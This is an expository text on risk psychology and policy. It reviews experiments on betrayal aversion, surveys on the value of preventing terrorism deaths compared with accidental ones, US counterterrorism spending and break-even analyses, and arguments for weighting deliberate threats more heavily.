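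The result about choosing for someone else suggests that participants were avoiding an unpleasant feeling, which is weaker when someone else will drive the car. This is more likely than that they simply put a very high value on avoiding deaths caused by airbags. If such a death really were 100 times as bad, protecting others from it would be just as important as protecting oneself.

Koehler and Gershoff (2005) themselves defend the choice in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. Sunstein had argued that moral rules of thumb can misfire, and they replied that the rule against betrayal by safety products may be sensible. One possible defence is that buyers who reject dangerous airbags press manufacturers to make better ones. Another is that a known defect suggests others that the crash tests missed. Both are plausible in a real showroom, but they are weak reasons to accept almost double the risk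 of death when the researchers have stated the risks of both cars.

### The problem of unknown odds

Players in the trust game gave their minimum acceptable probability without knowing what share of partners had chosen the equal split. Economists call unknown odds "ambiguity". Many people dislike it and would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red balls out of 100 than from one with an unknown mix. Bohnet and colleagues argued that ambiguity couldn't affect their results because they had asked for a cut-off. A player who would accept the gamble at 40 per cent should answer 40, whatever share of partners she thinks chose the equal split.

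Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, object that this is true only of people who follow the standard theory of rational choice, which most people don't. A player who gives a very high figure is almost certain to get $10, while one who gives a low figure will probably depend on a partner, with odds she doesn't know. So someone who dislikes unknown odds might give a high figure even if she is indifferent to betrayal.

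This would be harmless if it raised the figures equally in both games, but players may have had different beliefs about the odds in each. Li and her co-authors imagine a player who has some reason to think that 29 per cent of partners are honest, but has no idea how the experimenters filled the urn and considers every mix equally likely. They calculated what this player would answer if she had no aversion to betrayal at all:

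| Player's attitude to unknown odds | Trust game | Matched lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Dislikes them | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Barely dislikes them, but is too insensitive to differences in likelihood | 40 per cent | 31 per cent |

A player who dislikes unknown odds but doesn't care about betrayal would show a premium of 34 points, which is larger than the premium in any of the six countries. The beliefs are invented, so the figures only show what could happen.

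The researchers then ran an experiment with 248 students in Rotterdam, who could win €15 by betting on an unknown event. For some students, the event was the letter on a hidden card (A, B or C). For others, it was which of three snacks a partner would choose. For the rest, it was which of three ways a partner would divide money in a trust game. The snack group was the new control, because a partner's taste in snacks is as hard to know as a partner's honesty, but a snack choice doesn't make anyone feel betrayed.

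For each bet, the researchers looked for a known probability of winning €15 that the student considered equally attractive. For the cards, this averaged about 33 per cent for a bet on one letter and 60 per cent for a bet on two. A bet on one letter and a bet on the other two cover every possibility, so the figures would add up to 100 per cent if students were indifferent to unknown odds. They added up to 93, and the 7-point gap measures how much students disliked the unknown odds. The corresponding figures were 1 point for the snacks and −5 for the trust game, neither significantly different from zero.

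So the students disliked unknown odds that depended on cards but not those that depended on people, even people who could cheat. Li and colleagues conclude that there was no betrayal aversion. But their result also counts against the simplest version of their explanation, in which players ask for better odds because they dislike uncertainty about other people. They did find that students in the trust-game group were less sensitive to differences in likelihood than those in the other groups. In the calculation above, a player with this reduced sensitivity shows a premium of 9 points, compared with 22 points in Boston.

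The bets are also a weak test of whether betrayal hurts, because a student who bet that the partner would be selfish won €15 if the partner was. The measure averages bets on every outcome, so it shows how students felt about uncertainty over a partner who might cheat, not how they would feel if the cheating cost them money.

### What if the player never finds out?

Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser varied whether players would learn of a betrayal while keeping the unknown odds of betrayal the same. A player could split $10 equally with a partner or trust the partner with $30. The partner could then split the $30 equally or keep $28 and leave the player $2 (Aimone and Houser 2011, *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*).

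In the ordinary game, 65 per cent of players trusted their partner. In another version, a computer paid each player according to a random draw from all the partners' decisions, and 92 per cent took the risk. The odds of getting $15 were the same, and a player who got $2 knew that somebody had been selfish, but not whether it was her own partner. When players could choose between the two methods of payment, everyone took the risk, and 46 per cent chose the random draw, which hid what their own partner had done.

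In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, Aimone and Houser (2012) found that players invested about one-third less overall when they might learn that their partner had betrayed them. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain this, because payments depended on the same partners' decisions in both cases. This result is the best evidence that some people will give up money to avoid a personal betrayal. About 66 per cent of partners were selfish, so trusting paid $6.38 on average, $1.38 more than refusing.

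Their work also suggests that betrayal aversion can be useful. When partners knew that players would never find out who had betrayed them, 85 per cent acted selfishly, compared with 66 per cent otherwise. Some partners apparently avoid acting selfishly because they know that betrayal hurts. At the higher rate of selfishness, trusting was a losing bet, worth only $3.91 on average, and 59 per cent of players took it.

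A brain-imaging study by Aimone and others also supports the effect. According to the review *Trust Games and Beyond*, participants took the risk in 63 per cent of trials when a computer decided the outcome and 49 per cent when a person did, although men accounted for the difference. The review also describes contrary evidence from Fetchenhauer and Dunning, who told participants the odds. When the chance of a good outcome was 46 per cent, people preferred trusting a person to playing a lottery, and at 80 per cent they had no preference. However, nobody else gained from the lottery, so some people may have chosen to trust out of kindness to their partner.

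### How much of the premium remains?

Quercia (2016) repeated the original comparison with clearer instructions. Instead of naming a probability, players chose from a list that used frequencies, which are easier to understand. The premium remained, so confusion about the question doesn't fully explain it. Confusion is still a real concern, because with the original type of question, at most 40 per cent of players answered test questions about the rules correctly at the first attempt. Li and colleagues point out that clearer instructions don't solve the problem they raised, because players could still have had different beliefs about the two games.

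Aimone, Ball and King-Casas tried the obvious solution, which is to tell players that the odds are the same in both games. Each of their 56 students played both. On average, students asked for a probability only 4 percentage points higher when a person decided. Twenty-five asked for better odds from a person, 18 asked for better odds from chance, and 13 treated the two alike. A split of 25 to 18 could easily arise by luck. The students had played similar games before, which may have made betrayal less upsetting.

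Polipciuc (2022), in *Group identity and betrayal*, ran much the same experiment at Maastricht University, except that each student played only one of the two games. Shortly after the start of the academic year, the premium was about 8 points and only weakly significant. Seven months later it had disappeared. The first result comes from just 65 players, because most of the others had failed a test of the rules.

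The table compares the studies that used minimum acceptable probabilities:

| Study | Premium in percentage points | Did players know that the odds matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser, Boston | 22 | No |
| Bohnet and colleagues, six countries including the Boston data | 15 | No |
| Butler and Miller, Milan | 7 | No |
| Aimone and colleagues, Virginia | 4 | Yes |
| Polipciuc, first experiment | 8 | Yes |
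| Polipciuc, second experiment | −4 | Yes |

The premium tends to be smaller when players know that the odds match, as we would expect if different beliefs about the odds had inflated the earlier figures. Polipciuc reaches a similar view after reviewing the wider literature. Most studies that equalise the odds and tell players so find no significant role for betrayal aversion, although Aimone and Houser's is an exception.

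The effect is therefore probably real for some people, especially when they expect to find out who betrayed them. But 22 points is too high as a general estimate, and the average among strangers playing for small sums may be only a few points. People may react more strongly to betrayal by a doctor or a bodyguard, whom they have much more reason to trust than an anonymous student. The airbag experiments suggest this, but their choices were hypothetical, and none of the money games tested it.

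### Why a declared enemy cannot betray

The passengers on Pan Am Flight 103 never relied on the bomber's goodwill, so he hadn't betrayed them, although their families had good reason to hate him. The families could feel betrayed by an airline or airport that let the bomb on board. A family who lost someone on Flight 587 could also feel betrayed by the airline because of its pilot training, even though nobody meant any harm.

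Betrayal aversion predicts strong reactions to guardians who fail and partners who are disloyal, whether or not they intended the damage. It doesn't by itself explain strong reactions to a known rival, whom people never trusted. If someone fears a rival's missile more than an equally dangerous earthquake, the cause must be something else, such as malice, dread or the prospect of further attacks. Whether people can feel betrayed by an AI system in the same way is a separate question.

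Betrayal aversion can even make an accident seem worse than an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would pay twice as much to prevent a death caused by an enemy as one caused by bad luck, and one and a half times as much to prevent one caused by a trusted safeguard. The enemy's attack then gets only 1.33 times the weight of the failed safeguard. If people would instead pay three times as much to prevent the death caused by the safeguard, the failed safeguard would get more weight than the attack. In the earlier patrol boat example, people are quicker to suspect a rival navy than a friendly one of ramming a fishing boat on purpose, but they might well be angrier if they learned that a friendly navy had done so.

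People might also find betrayal worse when it comes from an outsider. Polipciuc tested this with first-year students whom the university had randomly assigned to groups of about 60 that took classes together. Players showed no more betrayal aversion towards members of other groups than towards their own, either at the start of the year or seven months later. Bacine and Eckel (2018) did find more betrayal aversion towards students from other residential colleges, but their players may have expected outsiders to be less honest. Neither study involved anything like enemies, so we can learn little from them about hostile states.

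A rival can betray only after the other side has begun to trust it, for instance by signing an agreement. Suppose a government values a successful arms treaty at 1, a failed one at 0 and no treaty at 0.6. If the treaty could fail only through an honest mistake, such as losing track of some old missiles, the government should sign when the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it could fail only because the rival cheats, and betrayal adds a cost of 0.5, the formula from the trust game raises the threshold to

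(0.6 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 73 per cent

If each treaty had a 70 per cent chance of success, the government would sign the first and refuse the second, even if failure would do the same damage. Betrayal aversion gives the government a reason to avoid a deal that could reduce the number of its rival's missiles, but no extra reason to fear those missiles before any agreement.

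## What people would pay and what governments spend to prevent attacks and accidents

Malice, dread and betrayal could each make people pay more to prevent a death, even if they judge its probability correctly. They would do so by raising the value people set on preventing each unit of damage, which is the last factor in the three-factor formula for how much weight a threat gets. Economists have tried to measure this value by asking people to choose between saving lives from one cause and from another.

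### Terrorism, natural disasters and traffic

For a 2009 study, the economist W. Kip Viscusi surveyed 1,108 Americans. According to Robinson and colleagues, he first reminded them how many people had died on September 11. He then asked them to choose between two policies that cost the same, one preventing deaths from terrorist attacks and the other preventing a different number of deaths from traffic accidents. Similar questions compared natural disasters with traffic accidents.

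A series of these choices reveals an exchange rate. Suppose someone would rather prevent 100 terrorism deaths than 80 traffic deaths, but would rather prevent 120 traffic deaths than 100 terrorism deaths. For this person, preventing one terrorism death is worth preventing between 0.8 and 1.2 traffic deaths.

People in a nationally representative sample valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic death, according to a summary by Vanderbilt Law School, where Viscusi taught.

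This only partly supports the idea that intended harm seems worse than equal accidental harm. People valued preventing terrorism deaths more than preventing natural disaster deaths, but not more than preventing traffic deaths, most of which are accidents. If malice alone made a death seem twice as bad, people should have valued preventing terrorism deaths more than preventing traffic deaths too.

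The result for natural disasters may also reflect how people see the victims more than how they see attackers. Viscusi suggested that people have less sympathy for disaster victims because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will cover the losses. A family might build on a flood plain because it expects the government to pay for repairs. He also thought that dread and lack of control raised the value of preventing terrorism. Either or both explanations could account for the ratio of almost two to one.

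The tie with traffic could equally hide a real premium for terrorism. Americans are much more likely to die on the road than in an attack, so a policy against traffic deaths protects them personally. Someone might think a stranger's death in an attack is 30 per cent worse than one on the road, but value road safety 30 per cent more because it protects his own family. He would then rate the two policies equally. But the reminder of September 11, if it had any effect, probably made terrorism seem more important.

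### Is preventing a terrorism death worth double?

Economists work out how many dollars a government should spend from the value of a statistical life, not from ratios like Viscusi's. This value is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the value is $6 million.

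Robinson and colleagues recommended that analyses of US homeland security rules value each death prevented at $6.5 million in 2008 dollars, with a likely range of $5.1 million to $8.2 million. The figure comes from the extra pay workers receive in jobs with a higher risk of death, so it mainly reflects accidents.

Their possible doubling for terrorism is an upper limit that also allows for uncertainty about the odds, and the direct evidence for it is weak. Of the 15 studies they reviewed, only Viscusi's covered terrorism, and it found no premium over traffic. The others covered hazards such as air pollution, cancer and train crashes.

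One of these, a 2006 study of 145 people in Britain, did include murder. People valued preventing a murder 0.8 to 1.9 times as much as preventing a pedestrian's death in an accident. Drownings and accidents at home fell in the same range. The highest ratios were 5.8 for fires in public places and 8.7 for rail accidents. Robinson and colleagues distrust ratios this large because the people who gave them seem to have put too little weight on the size of the risk. But even without those ratios, nothing in the study suggests that people value preventing murder distinctly more than preventing other kinds of death.

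Studies can also vary how dramatic a killing is while keeping it deliberate. In *Errata*, a correction to their article on mass shootings, Dalafave and Viscusi (2024) report how people chose between preventing deaths in mass shootings and preventing other gun homicides. When each policy saved 20 lives, 53 per cent of people called them equally good, and the rest split almost evenly. When one policy saved 50 lives and the other 20, 60 per cent chose the policy that saved 50 if it prevented mass shooting deaths, and 63 per cent chose it if it prevented other gun homicides. On average, then, people did not value preventing mass shooting deaths more than preventing other gun homicides.

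More than a quarter of people, however, chose to save 20 lives instead of 50. Some may care deeply about one kind of killing, but others probably answered carelessly, so an average exchange rate from such a survey can hide a lot of disagreement or noise.

When no enemy is involved, the cause of a hazard may have little effect on what people would pay to reduce it. Bosworth, Cameron and DeShazo (2005), in *Advances in Evaluating the Demand for Risk Prevention Policies*, asked a national sample of 1,511 Americans about programmes to reduce illness and death from polluted air, contaminated water, pesticides in food and road hazards. They found that the amount people would pay did not differ significantly by cause.

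People would pay about $60 to prevent one more death when a programme prevented 10, but only $3 when it prevented 200. Analysts who value every death in a catastrophic attack at the same $6.5 million assume that this decline doesn't happen.

### How Americans rank 100 risks

*Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman, 2018) studied how Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks, from cancer to volcanic eruptions. Comparing this many risks helps show where terrorism stands among all the problems a government might tackle, which choices between only two causes of death can't do. Each of 3,000 people saw 60 random pairs of risks. For some pairs, they said which risk had killed more Americans in the previous year. For others, they said which was more unfair to its victims or which the federal government should spend more to reduce. A risk's score was the share of its comparisons in which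 people chose it.

Of 100 risks, terrorism ranked third for spending, behind cancer and heart disease, but only 51st for deaths. Perceived deaths matched actual deaths fairly well across the risks, with a correlation of 0.82. Friedman concludes that Americans' priorities depend more on values than on mistakes about the facts. Other things being equal, a score 10 points higher for unfairness went with a score about 4 points higher for spending, compared with about 3 points for the government's responsibility to protect people and only about 1 for perceived harm.

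Intent probably matters because it makes a risk seem more unfair. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, respondents often explained their judgments of unfairness by citing whether someone had deliberately inflicted the risk, whether victims could control their exposure, and whether victims suffered extreme pain.

The ranks allow some closer comparisons:

| Risk | Rank for spending | Rank for perceived deaths |
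|---|---|---|
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 85 |
| Pandemics and plagues | 37 | 82 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 98 |
| Nuclear meltdowns | 49 | 94 |
| Homicides | 15 | 9 |
| Drunk driving | 23 | 7 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 |

People thought the risks in each group killed similar numbers of Americans, but gave higher priority to the deliberate one. Drunk driving ranked between homicide and ordinary car accidents, as we would expect if people respond to recklessness as well as intent.

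But these pairs still aren't equal in probability or damage. The question about deaths covered only the previous year, and respondents thought biological terrorism was more likely than pandemics to get worse and could do more harm in a disastrous year. The survey predates COVID-19, which probably changed how Americans rank pandemics. People also gave high priority to some harms that nobody intends, ranking contaminated drinking water fifth and air pollution sixth.

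Friedman's respondents were also more wrong about terrorism than the overall correlation suggests. The list included all 69 risks that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. Terrorism killed far fewer, so its correct rank for deaths was 70th at best, but respondents ranked it 51st. The survey asked only for comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people thought terrorism killed 50 Americans a year or 5,000. An exaggerated sense of the danger may explain some of the demand for spending, but probably not most of it.

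The survey is also correlational. People who already favour counterterrorism spending may call terrorism unfair to justify their view. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, an earlier study of 122 experts and 150 other people, found that worry largely explained how much people wanted action on a risk, and that worry depended heavily on how likely they thought the harm was. In Friedman's main analysis, however, worry had no significant effect after controlling for unfairness, responsibility and the other judgments. Worry and these judgments are closely related, so it is hard to tell which comes first.

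Artificial intelligence was also on Friedman's list and ranked 88th for spending. The survey didn't distinguish misuse from loss of control, and it took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

### What the United States spends

Survey respondents don't have to pay for the policies they prefer, whereas governments commit money when they set budgets. Estimates of US spending to prevent attacks vary widely, mainly because they include different things.

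The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, prominent critics of American counterterrorism policy, estimated in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014) how much annual spending had risen since September 11. Their *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018) gives newer annual and cumulative figures. Reason's *'Fairness' Outweighs Objective Data When Americans Evaluate Risks* gives a higher figure for 2017.

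| Estimate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $75 billion a year by 2009 | Increase in federal, state and local homeland security spending since September 11, including intelligence | Private spending, hidden costs of security rules, wars in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| $115 billion a year | Domestic counterterrorism | Nearly $50 billion in opportunity costs, overseas military action |
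| $175 billion in 2017 | Government counterterrorism | Not specified |
| Well over $1 trillion since 2001 | Increase in domestic homeland security spending | Overseas spending |
| $2.8 trillion since September 11 | Government counterterrorism | Not specified |

The last two totals run to about 2017. They differ by well over a trillion dollars, and overseas operations presumably account for much of the difference. Spread over 16 years, $2.8 trillion is $175 billion a year, the same as Reason's figure. The $75 billion and $115 billion figures are more useful for comparing precautions at home, because a war has other aims and effects.

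Terrorists killed 2,982 people in the United States in 2001 and 117 in the next 15 years. Mueller and Stewart compare these deaths with those from other hazards:

| Hazard in the United States | Period | Deaths a year | Annual risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2015 | 589,000 | 1 in 545 |
| Traffic accidents | 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Homicide | 2014 | 15,809 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Industrial accidents | 2014 | 4,821 | 1 in 66,000 |
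| Terrorism | 2001 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Natural disasters | 1999–2008 | 630 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Terrorism | 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million |
| Lightning | 2006–2015 | 31 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Terrorism | 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million |

The estimated risk from terrorism depends heavily on which years are counted. Including 2001 and the three decades before it makes the annual risk about ten times as high as in 2002–2016, because most of the deaths since 1970 happened on September 11, 2001. Bathtub drownings don't vary this much. Mueller and Stewart reply that tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from year to year, and analysts still estimate that risk.

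Car buyers, highway departments and police forces all pay for parts of road safety, so it has no comparable single budget. The cost per life saved is a better comparison. Mueller and Stewart's 2014 paper lists this cost for dozens of American safety rules, in 2010 dollars. A 1984 rule on seatbelts and airbags cost about $140,000 per life saved, and a 1989 rule on rear seatbelts cost $5.4 million. Spending another $75 billion on seatbelts could not save half a million lives a year, because the cheapest road measures are already in place and the next ones will cost more.

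Spending on natural epidemics is hard to separate from spending on ordinary medicine. Health care took 30 per cent of the federal budget in 2016, according to Friedman, and national security took 24 per cent, but most of each has nothing to do with epidemics or terrorism. Mueller and Stewart cite a more direct comparison by a group of experts assembled by the writer Bjørn Lomborg. The group estimated that $2 billion spent on wider immunisation and community nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives, mostly children's, while measures against transnational terrorism cost 3 to 25 times as much as their benefits were worth.

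This is a strong argument for immunisation but a poor test of the intent gap. Most of the children it would save presumably live in poor countries, so Americans may neglect them because they are foreign rather than because no enemy is trying to kill them.

### How many deaths must the spending prevent?

A break-even calculation shows how well a precaution would have to work to justify its cost. Dividing the extra $75 billion a year by $6.5 million for each death prevented gives

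$75 billion / $6.5 million = about 11,500 deaths a year

If preventing a terrorism death is worth twice as much, or $13 million, the spending would still have to prevent about 5,800 deaths a year to be worth its cost. That is almost two attacks on the scale of September 11 every year. So even the highest premium that Robinson and colleagues consider plausible can't by itself justify the spending.

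Mueller and Stewart get similar results. In 2014 they divided total domestic spending of about $100 billion a year by $14 million per life and said that the spending would have to prevent 6,000 to 7,000 deaths a year to break even, though the division gives just over 7,100. Their later article cites a break-even point of 11,797 lives a year.

Spending against deliberate harm can pass a cost-benefit test. The Los Angeles Police Department's yearly budget of $1.3 billion would be justified if it saved about 185 lives a year, valued at $7 million each. The city had about 300 homicides a year and a similar number of car accident deaths, and Mueller and Stewart think it plausible that there would be many more of both without the police.

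These calculations count only deaths, but attacks also destroy property and disrupt business. Mueller and Stewart therefore estimated the full cost of several attacks, using high figures for indirect losses. The last two columns show how many attacks of each kind security would have to prevent every year to justify $115 billion, and how many deaths that would mean:

| Attack | Deaths | Estimated total cost | Attacks to prevent each year | Deaths to prevent each year |
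|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | 2,975 | $250 billion | 0.46 | 1,400 |
| London, 2005 | 52 | $5 billion | 23 | 1,200 |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | 3 | $500 million | 230 | 690 |
| Orlando nightclub, 2016 | 49 | $425 million | 271 | 13,300 |

Counting all losses can lower the break-even number of deaths by about nine-tenths, though not if attacks resemble the one in Orlando, where indirect costs were small. In Boston, much of the estimated cost came from policing and shutting down the city, so counting it as damage is partly circular. If officials had kept Boston open, the attack would have cost less, so preventing a similar one would have been worth less.

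An analyst who doubles the value of a statistical life and then adds all the indirect losses from an attack may count some of the same fear twice. Mueller and Stewart say that the doubling already covers much of the indirect and emotional cost. Robinson and colleagues would double the value only to reflect how people feel about their own risk of death, and would account for wider public anxiety separately.

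A fuller version of the calculation allows for what older precautions already achieve. Mueller and Stewart assumed that measures in place before September 11, together with a more watchful public, would stop or reduce half of the damage, and that the extra spending would deal with another 45 per cent. For the extra spending to break even,

attacks a year without any security × cost of each attack × 0.45 = $75 billion

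They applied this to attacks like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010. At about $100 million each, there would have to be 1,667 such attacks a year without any security, or more than four a day, to justify the spending. If each attack cost $250 billion, like September 11, the formula would require only two every three years. That is still far more often than such attacks have happened, but it seems much less absurd than four bombings a day. The case for the spending therefore depends mainly on rare, very large attacks, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

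### Do few deaths show that the spending works?

Security measures may be the reason terrorists have killed so few Americans since 2001. If so, comparing spending on these measures with the remaining deaths leaves out the deaths they prevented.

Mueller and Stewart examined 124 plots by Islamist extremists to commit terrorism in the United States between September 11 and the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 in some form, and ten of those killed people, about six a year on average. The authorities stopped the other 97. Mueller and Stewart think those plots would have raised the toll to only 12 or perhaps 18 deaths a year if the authorities hadn't stopped them, because most of the plotters were incompetent.

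That is well below all the break-even figures. But the estimate covers only plots that somebody started and the authorities disclosed. It can't include people who gave up the idea because of security, although Mueller and Stewart argue that such people could easily have found an unprotected target. Including one prevented attack on the scale of September 11 would raise the estimate considerably, by almost 3,000 deaths or about 180 a year over the period, but even that is far below the lowest break-even figure.

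They also point out that the United Kingdom spends about half as much on counterterrorism as the United States in proportion to its size, yet had the same number of deaths, about six a year. But the United Kingdom has a much smaller population, so the risk to each person was about three times as high. In their own table, the annual risk of dying from terrorism in 2002–2016 was 1 in 11.8 million there and 1 in 39 million in the United States. The difference could mean that the American spending works or that the United Kingdom faces a bigger threat, and two countries aren't enough to tell.

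Friedman tested whether voters have this argument in mind. People who support counterterrorism spending only because it keeps deaths low should want to maintain it but not increase it. He therefore asked separately how the government should spend an extra $1 billion. Terrorism dropped only from third place to seventh, and the rankings for total and extra spending had a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that most supporters want more than to maintain an effective programme. However, people answering dozens of quick questions may not have thought carefully about the difference between total and extra spending.

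### What budgets can't tell us about psychology

Even spending that clearly fails a break-even test need not result from a stronger reaction to intentional harm. Governments also pay enormous sums per life saved where nobody means any harm, as these rules from Mueller and Stewart's list show:

| American safety rule | Year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in aircraft cabins | 1985 | $140,000 |
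| Fire-resistant aircraft seats | 1984 | $850,000 |
| Emergency lighting on aircraft floors | 1984 | $990,000 |
| Electrical equipment in coal mines | 1970 | $15.8 million |
| Asbestos ban | 1989 | $187 million |
| Ban on dumping hazardous waste on land | 1988 | $7.1 billion |
| Limit on formaldehyde at work | 1987 | $146 billion |

If counterterrorism spending of $115 billion a year saves 12 lives, the maximum under Mueller and Stewart's estimate for the disclosed plots, it costs $9.6 billion per life saved. That is slightly more than the waste rule and far less than the formaldehyde limit. But a rule that saves almost nobody can have an enormous cost per life while costing far less than $115 billion a year in total.

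The best examples of very expensive protection involve toxic substances. The three aircraft rules in the table saved lives cheaply, even though large airlines sometimes go a whole year without a death. People do seem willing to pay more for air safety. In a Swedish study that Robinson and colleagues reviewed, people valued a reduction in risk twice as highly for air travel as for taxi travel. But people can dread crashes and cancers too, so high spending could reflect dread as easily as intent.

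Public budgets also leave out much of what people pay for safety. Car buyers pay for airbags and factories pay to meet limits on chemicals, but neither counts as government spending. Security also takes private money and time, since companies hire guards for office buildings and passengers wait in airport queues. A government can pay for protection itself or make others pay, so comparing the budget of an agency that screens passengers with that of one that writes rules for carmakers may mostly show which method the government chose for each.

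Political incentives can raise spending further, even if officials feel no special fear of attackers. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, points out that a politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack follows, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A politician who cuts security gets the blame for any later attack. Agencies also have mandates and budgets to protect, and companies that sell security equipment have a reason to lobby for it. Industries that gain or lose from safety rules also have a reason to lobby, so lobbying could distort spending on accidents too.

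Weak analysis may also contribute, because officials who can't compare the benefits of two precautions may buy both. In 2010 a National Research Council committee found that the Department of Homeland Security's models for natural hazards were close to the best available, but it found no methods in the department adequate to support decisions about terrorism.

Budgets don't closely follow what voters say they want either. Friedman's respondents ranked warfare 24th as a spending priority, below diabetes and prescription drug overdoses, but the defence budget is far larger than that rank would suggest. They ranked terrorism third, and counterterrorism spending was in line with that, but the match doesn't show that public opinion caused the spending.

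Governments have also responded very differently to equally deliberate attacks. After the Lockerbie bombing, which killed 187 Americans, the United States relied mainly on police work and sought compensation for the families. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, including 280 Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost almost as many people as the United States did on September 11, but Canada didn't start a war or declare a global campaign against terrorism. Canada had less money and a much smaller army, but the United States had neither limitation after Lockerbie. Intent alone therefore can't explain why American spending rose so much after 2001.

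## When it is reasonable to treat an enemy's threat as worse

A government that spends more on stopping attacks than on stopping equally deadly accidents may be right to do so, even if its reasons are bad. There are five main arguments for giving a hostile threat extra weight, and they support different conclusions. The table matches them to the three-factor formula for weighting threats.

| Argument | What it changes, if it is sound |
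|---|---|
| Attackers adapt | The probability, and which defences are worth buying |
| A strong response deters | The benefit of responding, through fewer later attacks |
| One attack signals more to come | The probability, while the attackers may still be active |
| Attacks harm public order and the feeling of safety | The damage |
| A wrong makes a death worse | The value of preventing each death |

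A person can accept all five of these arguments and still get the facts right. An official who accepts them should still put the farmers' losses in Ames and Fiske's experiment at $2,862, not $5,120.

### Attackers move to the weaker target

Unlike earthquakes, attackers watch defences and look for gaps. Past attacks reflect the gaps they had found by then, so if they keep looking, past frequency will understate future risk.

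Suppose a town has two fuel depots, and a fire at either would kill 100 people. Each has a 1 in 100 chance a year of catching fire by accident, so the expected toll is one death a year at each depot. A safety system that stops nine fires in ten would save an expected 0.9 lives a year at either depot.

Now suppose the danger comes from a saboteur. Each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that he tries to start one fire. He picks the depot where he is more likely to succeed, and he always succeeds at an unguarded one. Without guards, the expected toll is again two deaths a year. Guarding only the east depot saves nobody, even if the guards would stop nine attempts in ten, because he goes to the west depot. Equally effective guards at both depots would cut the expected toll to 0.2 deaths a year.

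| What the town protects | Lives saved a year from accidental fires | Lives saved a year from the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| East depot only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both depots | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If a fire at the west depot would kill only 60 people, and the saboteur wants to kill as many as he can, guards at the east depot would save 0.8 lives a year by diverting him to the smaller target. The safety system there would still save more.

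Because an attacker can adapt by switching targets, a guard at one site can be worth less than accident prevention at the same price. This is a reason to prefer measures that work wherever the attack comes, such as catching the saboteur or enlarging the local burns unit, which would also help after an accident.

Official risk estimates often overlook what the attacker knows. A common formula multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by its consequences. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that this can lead defenders to spend money in the wrong places even when the experts' estimates are well calibrated, because attackers act on their own information rather than the defender's.

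In their example, an attacker can afford only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked and nobody had prepared. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut the deaths to 100,000, or partly for both, which would cut them to 200,000. The formula predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should prepare for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. He will then switch to A whenever it won't. The expected number of lives saved is:

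| Defence | Attacker has to guess | Attacker finds out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation for B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Partial preparation for both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The defender knows the same things in both columns, but the better choice differs. Brown and Cox also describe how publishing an estimate can make it wrong. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they are too hard, he will choose the third.

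Records of past attacks can similarly mislead defenders about which attacks to guard against. In another of their invented cases, attacks of one type have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of a second type only 11 per cent, yet the second type worked about twice as often for both elite and ordinary attackers. The first type had the higher overall rate because elite attackers nearly always used it, while ordinary attackers usually used the second. Stronger defences against the first type would push both groups towards the second, which works better for them.

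The chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent when the attacker can research both plans, compared with 60 per cent when he has to guess. Brown and Cox therefore go too far on one point, which is their claim that risk is lowest when he can research both. They reason that he will give up if neither plan would work. This does reduce the chance of an attempt from 100 to 72 per cent, but every attempt then succeeds.

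A sceptic can reply that real attackers learn much less than these examples assume. Mueller and Stewart found remarkably little innovation in terrorists' weapons and methods since September 11, apart from the use of vehicles. They also list failed predictions. In 2004 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison said a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through the next eleven years without one would have been only 9 per cent.

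Eleven quiet years are good evidence against an annual chance of 20 per cent, but hardly any evidence against 1 per cent, which would produce such a run about 90 per cent of the time. A lack of innovation also doesn't affect the depot example, because the saboteur only has to notice which depot has guards. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that attacks will become more frequent or deadlier, but not the advice about where to put defences.

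### A strong response deters

Punishing an arsonist may deter others, which has no equivalent for fires started by lightning. If would-be attackers weigh the likely consequences for themselves, a strong response that makes those consequences look worse prevents later attacks as well as dealing with the present one. Brown and Cox note that deterrence has no place in the risk analysis of safety systems but is important in security. Deterrence doesn't have to involve force, and they suggest that a defender could deter attackers by credibly showing that it has looked for its own weak points and prepared for attacks on them.

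Mueller and Stewart accept that security has deterred terrorists from attacking some targets, including military bases and aircraft, but they do not accept that it has deterred much terrorism overall, since attackers can easily find unprotected targets.

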